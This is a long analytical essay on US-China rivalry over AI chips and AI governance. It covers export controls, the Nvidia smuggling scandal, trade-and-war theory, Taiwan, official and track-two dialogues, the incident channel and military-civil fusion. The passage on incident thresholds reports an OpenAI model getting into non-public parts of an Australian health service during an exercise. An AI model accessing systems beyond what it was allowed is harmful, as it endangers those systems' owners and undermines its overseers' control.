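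American politicians mostly did not wait for the investigations. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate committee, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Huang had put national security at risk for profit and asked why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A White House spokesman said that America's most advanced chips must go to American innovators, "not Chinese shell companies". Analysts drew similar conclusions. Rostoum took the scandal as a sign of holes in American efforts to keep technology from China (2026, *The Nvidia Scandal Exposes American Blind Spots*). Scissors and Wong accused Washington of "aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit" (2026, *The Nvidia Fiasco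 Is an Opportunity for Congress*). Tian thought the case against Nvidia was serious even without Megaspeed (2026, *Nvidia degrades U.S. national security as Chinese military snags its chips*).

Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, argued that sweeping new restrictions would weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors, and that targeted enforcement would work better. Huang similarly told the House that shutting out American suppliers could help Huawei gain scale, which may be true even though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

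Even if every allegation is correct, the affair supports a narrower conclusion than many of the senators drew. It would show that an intelligence service can exploit a business relationship with a powerful executive and that Nvidia knew too little about its customers, but it would show nothing about joint research or student exchanges. Smuggling can also happen without friendly ties if there is a buyer, a middleman and a high enough price, and a ban tends to raise the price.

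The larger flow of computing power was probably legal. Drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that data centers in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies, under rules Washington had chosen. The licensing rule of November 2026 targeted that route. The rule could be justified without the spy scandal, though the scandal may well have made it easier to issue.

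### Whether trade restrains war

Anyone arguing for separation also has to answer the old claim that countries that trade with each other avoid war because they have more to lose from it. Political scientists usually test this by comparing pairs of countries in individual years, such as France and Germany in 1905, to see whether pairs that traded more had fewer militarized disputes. These disputes are threats, displays or uses of force between states, and most end far short of war.

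John Oneal and Bruce Russett are the best-known defenders of the claim that trade makes conflict less likely. They published results for 1950 to 1985 in *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997) and later extended the data back to the 1880s. For each pair of countries, they divided the trade between the two by each one's gross domestic product (GDP) and used the lower figure, reasoning that the less dependent country is freer to fight. They also controlled for distance, alliances, relative power, democracy and shared membership in international organizations. In *Triangulating Peace* (2001), they estimated that a pair one standard deviation more interdependent than the baseline had a 43% lower risk of a dispute in any year. A baseline risk of 3%, for example, would fall to 1.7%.

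Katherine Barbieri's *Economic Interdependence: A Path to Peace or a Source of Interstate Conflict?* (1996) covers pairs of countries between 1870 and 1938, with about 14,000 yearly observations. She found that pairs with extensive economic ties were more likely to have militarized disputes, although the ties made little difference to whether they went to war. Balanced relationships were somewhat safer than lopsided ones, but extensive ties offset that benefit.

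The studies cover different periods and also measure dependence differently. Barbieri measured trade with a partner as a share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett measured it as a share of GDP. A country with a GDP of $1,000 billion and total trade of $40 billion, half of it with one neighbor, would depend heavily on that neighbor by Barbieri's measure (50%) but barely at all by Oneal and Russett's (2%). Poor countries with little foreign trade often fit this pattern, and they often quarrel with the neighbors they trade with.

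Erik Gartzke thought that both sides should have been looking at financial ties. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), he studied disputes from 1950 to 1992 and added a measure of how freely money could cross each country's borders, based on restrictions recorded by the International Monetary Fund. Financially open countries had fewer disputes. Once he included this measure along with economic development and shared interests, neither trade nor democracy had a clear effect. In his explanation, a leader who threatens war frightens investors, and one who is willing to accept the financial losses is probably serious, so the rival can learn as much from the markets as from a fight. Allan Dafoe reanalyzed the data in 2011 and found that the effect of democracy came back, so the estimates depend a good deal on how researchers build the model.

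The direction of causation is also unclear, because countries that expect to fight may trade less beforehand. Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny allowed for this in 2004 and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in 2010 that trade does reduce conflict once the model properly accounts for the size of countries and the distance between them. On balance, trade as a whole probably reduces conflict a little, but the evidence isn't strong enough to rely on heavily.

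It is weaker still for AI chips. At the rate of the quarter to October 2026, a full year of Nvidia's licensed sales to China would equal about 0.03% of American GDP, so ending the trade would hardly change Oneal and Russett's figure for the two countries. Chips matter to both governments because of what they make possible, which none of these studies measured. Gartzke's theory may be more relevant, because Washington has restricted investment in Chinese AI and Beijing has long limited the movement of capital. If he is right, the two countries have lost some of their ability to show each other when they are serious.

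### Copeland's theory of expected trade

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results. He set out his theory in a 1996 article and tested it on two centuries of great-power rivalry in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argues that leaders' expectations about future trade matter more than its current volume. A country that needs a rival's goods has a strong reason to keep the peace if it expects to keep getting them. If it expects to lose them, it has a reason to fight before the loss weakens it.

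Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose continued trade is worth 10 to a country, losing it would cost 20 because industries have grown up around it, and a war would cost 8. If the country thinks trade will continue with probability p, the expected value of staying at peace is:

10p − 20(1 − p)

At p = 0.9, the expected value of peace is 7, compared with −8 for war. At p = 0.3, it is −11, so war is the better option. The country prefers war whenever p is below 0.4. A country that never depended on the trade neither gains from its continuing nor loses from its ending, so peace is worth 0 to it whatever the value of p, and it has no economic reason to fight.

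Supporters of engagement want to raise p, while supporters of separation want to eliminate the dependence that the 10 and the 20 represent. Either would work in this example, but the two approaches conflict because announcing a plan to separate lowers p immediately, and the dependence takes years to disappear. By Copeland's logic, the danger is greatest when a country has stopped expecting the trade but still depends on it.

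### 1914 and the oil embargo of 1941

People who doubt that trade keeps the peace usually begin with 1914, when Britain and Germany went to war even though Germany was one of Britain's best customers and London's insurers covered German merchant ships. The writer Norman Angell had by then become famous for arguing that conquest was no longer profitable.

Scholars disagree about what this proves. Copeland thinks German leaders feared that rival empires would shut them out of markets and raw materials. Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu argued in *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012) that the crisis started among the less integrated powers, Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, while the closely linked economies of western Europe had settled their earlier crises peacefully. The historian Nicholas Lambert argues in *Planning Armageddon* (2012) that the British navy planned to use London's control of shipping,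 finance and cables to wreck the German economy. In his account, the government tried this in August 1914 but soon backed off because the damage spread to Britain and to neutral countries, above all the United States. Other historians dispute how far the plan went. If Lambert is right, Britain tried to use the chokepoint effect a century before it had a name.

Trade before 1914 is only loosely comparable to the trade in AI chips. Britain and Germany traded almost every kind of good in both directions, with few restrictions, until the war began. AI chips flow mostly one way, and both governments already treat them as strategic goods. So the outbreak of war in 1914 shows that commerce doesn't guarantee peace, but it isn't evidence of what happens when a government cuts off a rival's supply of one vital product in peacetime. The great powers of 1914 also had no nuclear weapons to make them hesitate.

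Critics of export controls prefer the example of Japan in 1941. That July, Japan moved troops into southern Indochina, and President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States to restrain it. Officials then refused to release money for oil, and the freeze became an embargo. Japan had bought about four-fifths of its oil from America and held enough for perhaps two years. Its leaders decided to take the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies before its reserves ran out, and they attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering.

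This fits Copeland's theory well, but chips differ from oil. A chip keeps working for years after the supplier stops selling, while a navy burns its fuel. Japan could capture oil wells and have them running again within months, but an army that captured a chip factory would still need foreign machines, materials and software to run it. The biggest difference is timing. Japan grew weaker with every month it waited, whereas China's chip production is growing, and Beijing has even restricted purchases of American chips that Washington was willing to sell. If Beijing expects to need the United States less each year, it has a reason to wait.

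But a chip industry that catches up in ten years would not reassure officials in Beijing much if they came to believe that AI would settle the balance of power within two or three. Like Japan's leaders, they would then think they faced a deadline.

Defenders of separation can cite 1941 too, since the embargo could push Japan toward war only because Japan depended on American oil. But a Japan with its own oil would not necessarily have been peaceful. It was already fighting a war of conquest in China, and might have continued it more freely.

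### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's, in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. In 2001 the journalist Craig Addison gave the name "silicon shield" to the hopeful view that the chip industry protects Taiwan from invasion. An invasion would stop production, which would hurt China's economy as well as everyone else's and give the United States a powerful reason to defend the island.

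On this view, American controls are weakening the shield. In November 2024 Washington ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with its most advanced AI chips. China still buys many other chips from Taiwan, so an invasion would still hurt it, but it would no longer lose the chips that matter most in the AI contest. Copeland's theory supports this view, because Beijing can hardly expect that trade to return. Destroying Taiwan's chip factories would now hurt American AI companies far more than Chinese ones, which makes the factories a tempting target for a government that feels it is losing.

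Defenders of separation answer that the silicon shield was always risky, because it made the American economy depend on chips from an island a hundred miles from China's coast. If TSMC's plants in Arizona and elsewhere can replace more of Taiwan's output, Beijing will have less power over Washington when it threatens the island. And if Chinese factories can meet Chinese demand, Beijing will have no economic motive to take over TSMC. That motive was already weak, since occupiers could not run the plants without foreign help.

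A United States that can make its own chips is harder to blackmail, but it has one less reason to fight for Taiwan. Keeping China dependent also causes problems. In *Broken Nest* (2021), for example, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested that Taiwan deter an invasion by threatening to destroy TSMC's factories. The threat works only if China needs the chips those factories make, so export controls weaken it each year.

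A Chinese leader deciding whether to invade Taiwan would think about sovereignty, the American military and his own hold on power before he thought about chips. Beijing had claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC opened in 1987. Chips might still tip a close decision. If so, separation is most dangerous while China has lost access to Taiwan's best chips and America still relies on them, as is largely true in 2026.

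### How long restrictions give leverage

A lead and a chokepoint are useful only while they last. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines how Chinese developers may be escaping American pressure by building on open models that anyone can download and change.

The researchers combined Chinese policy documents, records of model releases, scientific papers, authors' company affiliations, American patents and activity on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Their central test uses GitHub forks, the copies developers often make of someone else's project when they want to build on it. They counted forks in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidized American chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared activity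 linked to China with activity linked to the United States, and projects involving large language models with other projects.

After the events, every 1,000 language-model projects gained about 143 extra forks (copies) a week in the Chinese series and about 12 in the American one. The gap was widest around the export controls that directly limited access to advanced computing. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted more than American researchers toward methods that need less computing power, such as compressing models and running them on small devices.

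The result is suggestive, but the method has a serious weakness. Jin and colleagues could not see where most developers were, so they inferred location from the time of activity. They assigned hours 0 to 17 to China, which is 18 hours out of 24, and the rest to the United States. If the times are in Universal Time, as GitHub's usually are, the Chinese series also includes working hours in India and Europe and the morning on America's east coast. A series that covers more people would show a bigger rise in absolute numbers even if interest grew at the same rate everywhere.

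Timing is also a problem, because DeepSeek released its V3 model less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, and a popular new model leads people to copy code regardless of US policy. Comparing language-model projects with other software does not remove that effect. Chinese policy had also encouraged open collaboration since at least 2015, well before the chip controls. The researchers describe their finding as an association, and it would be unwise to read it as causal.

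Other findings in the study fit the description of decoupling less well. Developers in both countries adopted each other's open models, and Chinese and American scientists mentioned Chinese models at similar rates. American patents hardly ever mention Chinese models, although researchers at American companies use them, possibly because the companies' lawyers prefer not to disclose this. The chip trade has shrunk far more than the exchange of open models.

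The study doesn't estimate how long American leverage will last. Open models reduce China's need for American models and help it get more out of each chip, but training a leading model still takes many chips, which Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers will have to supply. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues that Washington is "building the very rival it fears" by pushing Chinese companies toward local suppliers. He also points to the $47 billion chip fund that Beijing launched in 2024 and to its efforts to steer companies away from Nvidia. Both continue a push for domestic chips that began before the export controls, so they are partly evidence against his argument.

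How long American leverage lasts depends on how quickly China replaces American chips. If China's dependence on them fell by 20% a year, half of the leverage would be gone in about three years. At 5% a year, it would take more than thirteen. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and China's recent reluctance to buy H200s could be a sign of real progress or a bluff that hurts China itself. Either way, the leverage is likely to shrink, so Washington has a reason to trade some of it for something longer-lasting, such as an agreement, while Beijing still wants what Washington is withholding.

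## The case for limiting technology while keeping channels open

Washington can trade some of its shrinking leverage for an agreement only if Chinese officials are still willing to talk. Many specialists therefore want to keep technology with serious military uses away from China, leave ordinary science unrestricted, and keep the two countries' governments and experts in contact. They reject both full separation and a return to the openness of the 2010s.

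This middle view depends on separating knowledge of a rival's intentions from knowledge of how to build things. Engineers who talk with their counterparts in the other country tend to share both. Diplomats, military officers and political scientists mostly share knowledge of intentions, since they can explain why a government put its forces on alert without knowing how to make a chip. People who hold the middle view can therefore support fairly tight limits on engineering exchanges and still expect useful conversations, though they disagree about how tight the limits should be.

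### Scharre, the CSIS project and Bessent

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, approaches the issue in terms of military power. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), he treats computing hardware as a major American advantage. He supports controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them, but he doesn't want to push China into building its own chip industry sooner than necessary. In a January 2023 essay for Foreign Policy, *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China*, he argued for keeping Chinese companies dependent on American technology. He is most interested in military talks. In 2021, he and the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons, modeled on a 1972 agreement that kept American and Soviet warships from provoking each other at sea.

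*U.S.-China Scholarly Recoupling*, a 2024 report, accepts that some research needs protection but treats most scholarly contact as safe, and as necessary for the two governments to understand each other. The report came from a project led by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. The project grew out of visits that Scott Kennedy of CSIS and Wang Jisi of Peking University made to each other's countries in 2022, when the pandemic had nearly stopped such travel.

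In a speech in New York on November 10, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States aimed to "de-risk, not to decouple" from trade with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the new AI talks to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Ten days later, he told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead, which he called the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne).

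These versions would treat the same person differently. Suppose a Chinese graduate applies to an American university to study how to train models with fewer chips. Scharre would probably let her in unless she came from a university with close military ties. The CSIS project's approach would require officials to name a specific danger before refusing her. Bessent's slogan doesn't settle her case, because he was talking about trade and mainly wants officials, farmers and investors to stay in contact. The Trump administration could follow his version fully even as scientific exchange between the two countries ended.

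### Official talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired them with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) reported that both governments called the meeting "constructive". The newsletter Geopolitechs (2024) translated China's account and found very limited consensus and no agreement. The White House said the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese said they objected to American restrictions, including those on chips.

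The choice of Yang suggests that the Chinese government saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had once used climate talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the agencies that usually negotiate on AI governance played only a supporting part. That August, a Chinese press release about a meeting between Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Jake Sullivan pointed to a second round (Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024)), but none took place under Biden.

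When Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and had promised to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Eighteen months later, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) described the nuclear statement as still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

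The Lima statement covers only the decision to fire, not the systems that inform it. A president who orders a launch because an AI system has mistakenly reported incoming missiles would still be in control in the sense the two leaders agreed on. Neither government offered the other a way to check compliance. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and suggests that the two countries look for red lines they could both accept. Finding them would take much more technical work than the Lima statement did.

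The next step came after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date, agenda or lead agency, and Asia Society noted that Washington had issued no matching statement. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared how the two governments described the summit as a whole and concluded that the US had emphasized deals while China had emphasized a doctrine.

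Beijing had a practical reason to want these talks. Anthropic had just given a small group of users access to Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026), Lizzi Lee, a specialist on China's economy, recounts that Chinese officials at first suspected hype, or a pretext for shutting China out. They then worried that American companies would have tools that could break into Chinese telephone and logistics networks, while Chinese defenders had nothing comparable. In this case, China's lack of access to American technology made Beijing more interested in talking.

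Xi's state visit to Washington that September produced the first definite arrangements. The two governments agreed to create a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. China's foreign ministry put these seventh on its list of results, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The American wording differs slightly from the Chinese. The Chinese ministry promised the next exchange "in November", while the White House said "by November". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The ministry continued to call it AI.

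The ministry added that the two countries' militaries would conclude a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though the analysts it cited thought new working groups might keep disputes from growing. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supported dialogue but wrote almost immediately that it must not "drift toward global governance".

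Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be "involved" in military decisions that use AI. In a single interview, he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a target in a skirmish between patrol boats, but the second might not, even though a skirmish can start a war. "Involved" is also vague enough to include an officer who switched the system on hours earlier.

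According to China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". If the plan includes an agreed text on military AI, that text would be more useful than Bessent's recollection, because Chinese officers could read what their own government had accepted. The same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

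### What the incident channel still needs

Bessent wants each government to tell the other quickly about any serious incident involving its AI models. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not said publicly which incidents would count, who would staff the channel or what the recipient of an alert should do, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also had not announced a separate date for the November exchange.

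The definition of an incident is probably the hardest of these to settle. Before the September summit, American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but that leaves a lot to judgment. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's records. If the computers had belonged to China's health ministry, Washington could have sent an alert only after OpenAI noticed the break-in and told the American government, and officials decided that a break-in with no known victims was serious enough to admit to a rival.

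A low threshold for sending alerts also has a drawback. If American models did something unauthorized 400 times a year and two of those cases involved Chinese government networks, an office in Beijing that received all 400 alerts would soon stop reading them carefully. If Washington instead waited until it was sure which cases mattered, it might send only those two, but days late. By then Chinese investigators might have found an intrusion themselves and concluded that it was an attack.

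An alert can also fail because the recipient doesn't believe it. The recipient may suspect a lie, since a government caught spying has a strong motive to blame a malfunctioning model. According to EconoTimes's summary of his essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Engineers could help by agreeing in advance what evidence should come with an alert, such as records of the model's actions.

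This requires people who understand the models and have the authority to speak for their government. Asia Society argues that neither country has combined the two. In Washington, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows the most about testing advanced models, but it can't stop a company from releasing one. In April 2026 the White House forced out the center's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. The National Security Agency has both expertise and influence, but Chinese officials would be unlikely to welcome a US intelligence agency as their first partner. Bessent has the president's confidence, but his staff is small.

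China has a similar problem. Several ministries, the security services and the army have some claim to AI policy, but none is clearly responsible for judging how dangerous an advanced model is. Asia Society blames the end of the Geneva talks mainly on this kind of weakness, since generalists ran the talks and left with the Biden administration. That seems to understate the politicians' responsibility, because the Trump administration could have sent other generalists and chose not to for more than a year. But if the two governments want to share test methods, as Bessent expected in November, a shortage of qualified officials could well delay them.

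In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would write shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for alerts and review each incident afterward. Its members would include technical officials and company representatives as well as diplomats. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They value the agreement because its meetings have been regular and its scope narrow.

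### Track-two dialogues on AI

Experts outside government have held such discussions for longer. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of dialogues at think tanks and universities. The best known among scientists is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which first met near Oxford in October 2023. Its participants have included the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. Other prominent Chinese participants are Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who has chaired an expert committee on AI governance for the Chinese government.

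At Oxford, the participants called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed that no AI system should cross certain red lines, which were copying or improving itself without explicit human approval, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own, and deceiving its makers. In Venice that September, they urged governments to set up authorities that could detect AI incidents and to prepare jointly for emergencies. A meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 dealt with keeping very capable systems under human control.

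Their effect on policy is hard to trace. The Venice proposal resembles the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on two years later, but many other people had suggested something similar, and Lee's account of Mythos explains Beijing's interest without reference to the scientists. Neither government has adopted the red lines as a set. The clearest connection to policy is that Xue and Yao have also been involved in the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions founded in 2025 to represent the country in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes. Their involvement gives the ideas a route to Chinese officials, but it doesn't show that officials acted on them.

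A different dialogue is somewhat more likely to have had influence. From 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua CISS brought together former officials, retired officers and scholars to discuss AI and national security. They considered keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions years before Biden and Xi met in Lima. But American officials had made a similar commitment about their own weapons in 2022, so the idea could have come up in Lima without the dialogue.

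Track-two meetings also draw a selective group. The scientists who meet in Venice to discuss catastrophic risk mostly agree about it already, and their agreement reveals little about what either country's defense ministry plans to do. Tsinghua CISS makes a more modest case for such meetings, saying they supplement official talks by keeping communication going and building expert consensus that official talks can use later. The meetings did this between Geneva in 2024 and Beijing in 2026, when the official talks had stopped.

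### How military hotlines worked in 2001 and 2023

A direct line is only useful if someone answers it. The leaders of the United States and China have had one since 1998, but it was little help on April 1, 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing at a Chinese air base. American officials tried for hours to reach senior officials in Beijing without getting an answer.

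China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, releasing them after the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, signed a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission. Prueher was a retired admiral who had dealt with Chinese officers while commanding American forces in the Pacific. American and Chinese officials in Beijing resolved the crisis through diplomacy after telephone contact had failed.

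The two defense ministries opened their own phone line in 2008. In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defense ministry later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere. Diplomats stayed in touch. Biden said afterward that Xi had not known the balloon was there. If so, Beijing's top leaders may not have been able to explain it to Austin at first, even if Wei had taken the call.

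Chinese officials seem to have had two reasons for not answering. An officer who speaks to Americans in a crisis before the leadership has decided its position takes a considerable personal risk. Chinese strategists have also objected that reliable crisis lines make it safer for American planes and ships to operate close to China, which Beijing wants to discourage. Adding more phone lines would not remove either reason.

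The military link has worked at least once. In October 2020 and January 2021, American intelligence indicated that Chinese leaders feared an attack by the United States. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called General Li Zuocheng to tell him that none was coming, and Li took the calls. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa report in *Peril* (2021) that Milley reminded Li they had known each other for five years. That may have made his reassurance more credible, though nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how much it achieved.

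Official channels can't replace ordinary ties, but stronger ties don't guarantee that a call will be answered. Beijing left US calls unanswered both in 2001, when study and trade between the two countries were growing fast, and in 2023, when scholars had much less contact. Ordinary ties can help officials interpret the silence. An adviser who has spent years among Chinese officials might say that an unanswered call probably means everyone is waiting for instructions, while a government without such advisers could take the silence for preparation to attack. An AI incident would increase the risk of misreading if the systems involved acted faster than the Chinese leadership could agree on a reply.

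The record also weakens the proposal to model an AI channel on the maritime agreement. China canceled a meeting under that agreement in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and the talks did not resume until April 2024. They have been useful for discussing safety in calm periods, but China is also willing to suspend them when it is angry. An AI alert office would be safer if both governments agreed from the start to keep it running during disputes and tested it regularly, so that they had already used it before a real alert.

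### Whether new restrictions undermine the talks

The main objection to the middle view is that limiting technology and keeping channels open interfere with each other. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who also contributed to the DigiChina forum, warned of a cycle in which "every control invites retaliation" and the damage spreads to companies and allies. Chinese commentators expected further American curbs even as the two governments prepared for talks in Washington (Asia Times, 2026).

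The two governments' shared language hides the same conflict. At their meeting in September, Trump and Xi agreed to build relations on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Wang Yi said that fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). American chip controls exist to preserve an advantage, so by Wang's definition they break the agreement the talks are supposed to serve.

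Events in the autumn of 2025 support Triolo. On September 29 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on listed Chinese companies to any firm they owned at least half of. Ten days later China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, and Trump said he saw no reason to meet Xi as planned. They did meet, in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. A restriction had nearly ended the talks, and to save them each government had to suspend its new rules for a year.

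November 2026 went differently. The Commerce Department issued its curbs on chips in overseas data centers on Monday the 16th, and they took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. The two men still met for an hour. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader before, and that they hugged. If Bessent is right, they also reached their most important agreement on military AI since the earlier curbs took effect. The claim that any new restriction wrecks the talks is too strong.

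But Shenzhen was in some ways an easy test, because China was hosting leaders from around the Pacific and had good reason to avoid a public quarrel. Any damage may also appear later and be less visible. Chinese officials could keep attending the dialogue but refuse to discuss how they test their models, for fear that Washington would use what it learned to design the next control. American officials might also hold back, because a good test for dangerous hacking ability reveals something about how to hack.

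Earlier restrictions fit this pattern. The first broad chip controls, in October 2022, came five weeks before Biden and Xi met in Bali. The second set came seven months before the Geneva meeting, where the Chinese delegation spent part of the time complaining about the controls. These restrictions have mostly made talks less productive without stopping them. Disputes over Taiwan have done more to close channels. China cut off military talks after Pelosi's visit, and in July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to the island.

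The leaders expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami in mid-December. American planners had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it as a backdrop for that meeting, according to Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*. They have also asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on the incident channel would probably have to come from the two governments alone. The two governments' most urgent business is the trade truce, which expires on January 10, 2027. If they let it lapse and resume tit-for-tat restrictions on chips and rare earths, the AI talks will face a much harder test than they did in Shenzhen.

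## How AI companies were drawn into state rivalry

Private companies own most of the AI that Trump and Xi will discuss in Miami. Both governments now count those companies as part of their national strength, and people disagree about how this happened. Some blame the governments for forcing the companies to serve national goals. Others think the companies volunteered because defense work pays, or promoted the rivalry to win contracts and fend off regulation.

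American companies mostly joined the rivalry voluntarily, and several promoted it. Washington did not begin to punish a company for setting conditions until 2026. Beijing has much stronger powers to compel companies, but most of the military suppliers that researchers can identify seem to have bid for the work because they wanted it.

### Military-civil fusion in practice

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged military-linked state companies to make civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi made it central to his defense policy. It is meant to give the armed forces civilian technology and to bring some competition into an inefficient defense industry.

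The Chinese companies best known abroad joined a different program, which the press called the national AI team. The science ministry chose the first four members in 2017 and gave them non-military assignments. Baidu got self-driving cars, Alibaba city management, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek speech recognition. The ministry later added SenseTime, Huawei and others. It asked members to build platforms that smaller companies could use, mostly in fields where the members already led.

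The Chinese state can ask companies for much more than that. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work. A company with three or more Communist Party members has to let them form a party branch, and state investors hold small stakes with special rights in units of some large internet companies. Informal pressure probably matters more. In 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days before it was due, and the next year they fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion. A founder who remembers that would be unlikely to publicly refuse to work with the army. Beijing could therefore force an AI company to work for it, but these powers don't show how often it does.

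Procurement records give a better idea of who works for the military. McFaul and his co-authors, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in 2023 and 2024. The purchases ranged from language models to drones. Of the 1,560 organizations that won at least one contract, the researchers looked closely at the 338 that won two or more. State-owned defense groups and research institutes with military ties were 11 of the top 15. But 243 of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, and they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions.

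Companies had good commercial reasons to bid for PLA contracts. A public contract can lead to others that the PLA awards by invitation, military work often pays better than the crowded civilian market, and registered suppliers get subsidies. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI* also describes tax incentives for civilian companies that adapt their products. Sichuan Tengden, a bidder created by a former fighter designer at a state institute, sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan.

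The study leaves out classified contracts, and some of the companies that reported no state ownership almost certainly have hidden ties. The contracts were also small. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether military-civil fusion had brought in the new suppliers, who might have entered the market anyway once AI became useful to armies.

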